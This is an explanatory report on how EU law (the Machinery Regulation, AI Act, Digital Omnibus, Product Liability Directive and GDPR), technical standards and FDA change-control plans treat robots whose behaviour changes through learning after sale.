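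A draft European standard, prEN 50742, will give more detail on protecting machines from corruption. *Safety of machinery* (2026), from the standards seller iTeh Standards, says the standard can be used for designing logs and evidence collection, among other things.

### When a change creates new duties

If someone substantially modifies a machine after sale, that person takes on the manufacturer's duties and has to assess it again. The European Union counts a change as substantial only if it meets several conditions:

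1. Someone makes the change by physical or digital means after sale.
2. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
3. It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
4. It makes new protective measures necessary, either guards or devices that require a change to the safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

Most learning would probably fall outside this definition. If the manufacturer planned for the robot to learn grip force, the change was foreseen. If the robot learned something unexpected, deleting the lesson might fix the problem without any new guard. The duties also fall on the person or company that made the change, and it is unclear who that is if the robot learned by itself.

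The rule matters more when people teach robots. A restaurant that trains its robot to chop vegetables could legally become its manufacturer if the original manufacturer didn't plan for the robot to use knives and the new task requires extra protection. A family that did the same at home would not become the manufacturer, because the regulation exempts non-professional users who modify a machine for their own use.

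Even without a substantial modification, the original manufacturer must correct, withdraw or recall a machine it sold if it has reason to believe the machine doesn't comply. If the robots in a fleet share weights, the manufacturer could have to correct all of them because of one dangerous lesson.

### Home robots may fall under other laws

The Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances intended for domestic use if they fall under the EU law on low-voltage electrical equipment or the one on radio equipment. The preamble gives the example of a washing machine with Wi-Fi, which falls under the radio law. The regulation doesn't define "household appliance". A robot vacuum cleaner easily fits the term, but it is less clear whether a humanoid that cooks, lifts and carries does.

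If a home humanoid counts as an appliance, the rules on self-evolving behaviour don't apply to it. The other two laws still require it to be safe but have no comparable rules on machines that learn. Home humanoids, which meet the widest range of situations, could then have the least specific rules. The regulation also excludes machines built specially for temporary research use in laboratories, which probably covers some of the robots in published experiments.

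### The AI Act and the changes of July 2026

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains more detailed rules on continued learning. They apply to high-risk AI systems, which include some safety components of products that need outside assessment.

Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act requires developers of systems that continue to learn after sale to reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the input for later operations. The act calls this a feedback loop. A robot that stores a failed grasp as a success and later copies it has a similar problem, although the article refers to biased outputs, not to errors in general.

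Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification normally requires a new assessment. For a system that keeps learning, however, changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them before the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. For example, a company could use this exception to let a detector adapt to new lighting within stated limits, but not to let it learn without restriction.

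The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, stopped most of the AI Act from applying directly to machines under the Machinery Regulation. Instead, the Commission has to add matching safety requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by August 2, 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that, in principle, a machine manufacturer won't need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

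| Rules | Date they apply |
|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | January 20, 2027 |
| AI Act rules for high-risk uses listed in its Annex III, such as biometric identification | December 2, 2027 |
| AI Act rules for high-risk AI in regulated products | August 2, 2028, a year later than first planned |
| AI requirements added to the Machinery Regulation | By August 2, 2028 |

For up to 18 months, manufacturers may be working under the Machinery Regulation without the added AI requirements, but the regulation's own limits on learning apply from the start.

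The Omnibus lists which parts of the AI Act the Commission has to reflect. The list includes the rules on feedback loops, documentation, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents, but not Article 43(4). The practical result may be similar, because the Machinery Regulation already excludes planned changes from its definition of a substantial modification. But Article 43(4) requires the provider to write down the planned changes before the first assessment, which gives an assessor something definite to check. Much will depend on how closely the Commission follows the AI Act's documentation rules.

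The Omnibus also rewrote the AI Act's definition of a safety component. A component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. According to the preamble, a system intended only for automation or convenience doesn't fulfil a safety function, which suggests that an ordinary task policy wouldn't either. But the definition also includes any component whose failure endangers people or property. Read literally, that could cover a policy that controls a heavy robot arm.

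The Omnibus removed machinery from the list of products to which the AI Act's high-risk rules apply directly, but left radio equipment on it. A home robot with Wi-Fi that counts as a household appliance could therefore be directly subject to those rules if its AI meets the other conditions for high-risk status.

### Liability for what a robot learns

Unlike safety rules, which apply whether or not anyone gets hurt, the EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) governs compensation when a defective product causes harm. It covers products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, and treats software as a product. An injured person normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

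Under Article 7, a court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning or acquire new features after sale. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm caused by that behaviour. A company therefore can't defend itself simply by showing that the robot was safe on delivery and learned a dangerous grip later.

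Manufacturers have a defence if the defect probably didn't exist when they put the product on the market. They lose it if the defect comes from software or a related service that remains under their control. This exception clearly covers a company that retrains a policy on its own computers and sends new weights to the fleet. It is less clear whether it covers a lesson that the robot stores locally after watching a resident. An injured person could argue that the defect was there from the start, because the company sold a robot that could learn to use too much force.

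A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. These presumptions may help people injured by a robot running a learned policy, since they can't inspect the policy's weights.

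An injured person generally has three years to start a claim after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, but the Machinery Regulation requires the record of safety decisions to be kept for only one year. The company may therefore have lawfully deleted the record by the time a lawyer asks for it.

### What the technical standards leave open

Manufacturers often show that they comply with the law by following technical standards. *Machinery Expert Group (MEG)*, from the construction-equipment makers' association CECE, reports that the Commission aims to carry most existing harmonised standards over to the Machinery Regulation. This gives manufacturers continuity, but many of those standards predate robots that learn in use.

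The ISO 10218 standard, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots and their installation in workplaces. Its requirements, such as those on stopping, speed and contact with people, are useful whatever a robot has learned. But it has no specific procedure for approving what a robot learns after installation.

The 2014 edition of ISO 13482, a standard for personal care robots, covers hazards from incorrect autonomous decisions. A manufacturer can use it to plan for a robot that mistakes one object for another. There is still no settled way to retest a robot after the way it makes decisions changes. A revision of the standard is meant to widen its scope to service robots more generally.

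The ISO 25785-1 project addresses industrial robots, including humanoids, that must actively keep their balance. An emergency stop can make these robots fall, even if they never learn anything new.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in 2024, discusses how developers can use AI in functions that keep people safe. It only offers guidance, so a manufacturer can't use it alone to certify a robot that keeps changing.

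### The United States and pre-approved change plans

American regulators don't generally approve household or factory robots before sale. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can seek recalls of dangerous consumer products, and companies must promptly report defects that could create a substantial hazard. Workplace safety law places duties on employers. These rules can apply to a robot that has learned something dangerous, but mostly after the danger has appeared.

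Medical devices are different, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already has a procedure for software that changes. In 2022 Congress gave it explicit authority to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without asking for approval each time. FDA guidance divides a plan for AI software into three parts:

1. A description of the planned changes.
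2. A protocol for making and testing them, including the data, the retraining method and the results that a new version must achieve.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will control the risks.

A robot manufacturer could write a similar plan for unloading dishwashers. The plan might let the robot learn where a family keeps its plates and adjust the height of its grasp by up to five centimetres. It would require each new version to pass a fixed set of old tasks and forbid any increase in force. If the robot learned to carry knives, that change would fall outside the plan and need new approval.

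This would work best for narrow changes with measurable results. A manufacturer can describe a range of grasp heights, but not every rule that a general-purpose robot might infer from its mistakes. The FDA also has specialists who review the plan before sale. A manufacturer that assesses its own machine under European law could write an equally detailed plan, but outsiders might not read it until something went wrong.

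### Privacy and the robot's memory

A home robot's memory can contain images of residents, children and guests, and notes about where people keep their medicines and when they are away. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask a company to erase their personal data. The regulation doesn't cover purely personal or household activities, so footage that a family keeps only on its own robot may be exempt, but a company that collects the footage to retrain its robots has to comply.

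The same images may be the best evidence of how an accident happened. Suppose a robot injures a resident, and a guest who was in the room asks the company to delete all video of the visit. The GDPR allows the company to keep data it needs to meet a legal obligation or handle legal claims. The injured resident can also ask the company to keep data about them for a claim and restrict other uses of it.

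These exceptions don't justify keeping everything. The Machinery Regulation lets companies use its five-year and one-year records only to show authorities that a machine complies, so a company can't use the duty to keep them as a reason to keep video for retraining. The one-year record may not need video, because distances, speeds and blocked commands could show what the safety filter did without showing anyone's face.

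Personal data is harder to delete once a model has been retrained on it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. Deleting a family's video may therefore not be enough if someone could still extract information about them from the weights. Methods such as VLA-Forget can't yet prove that the information is gone, so a company that wants to honour deletion requests has good reason not to train the shared weights on household video.
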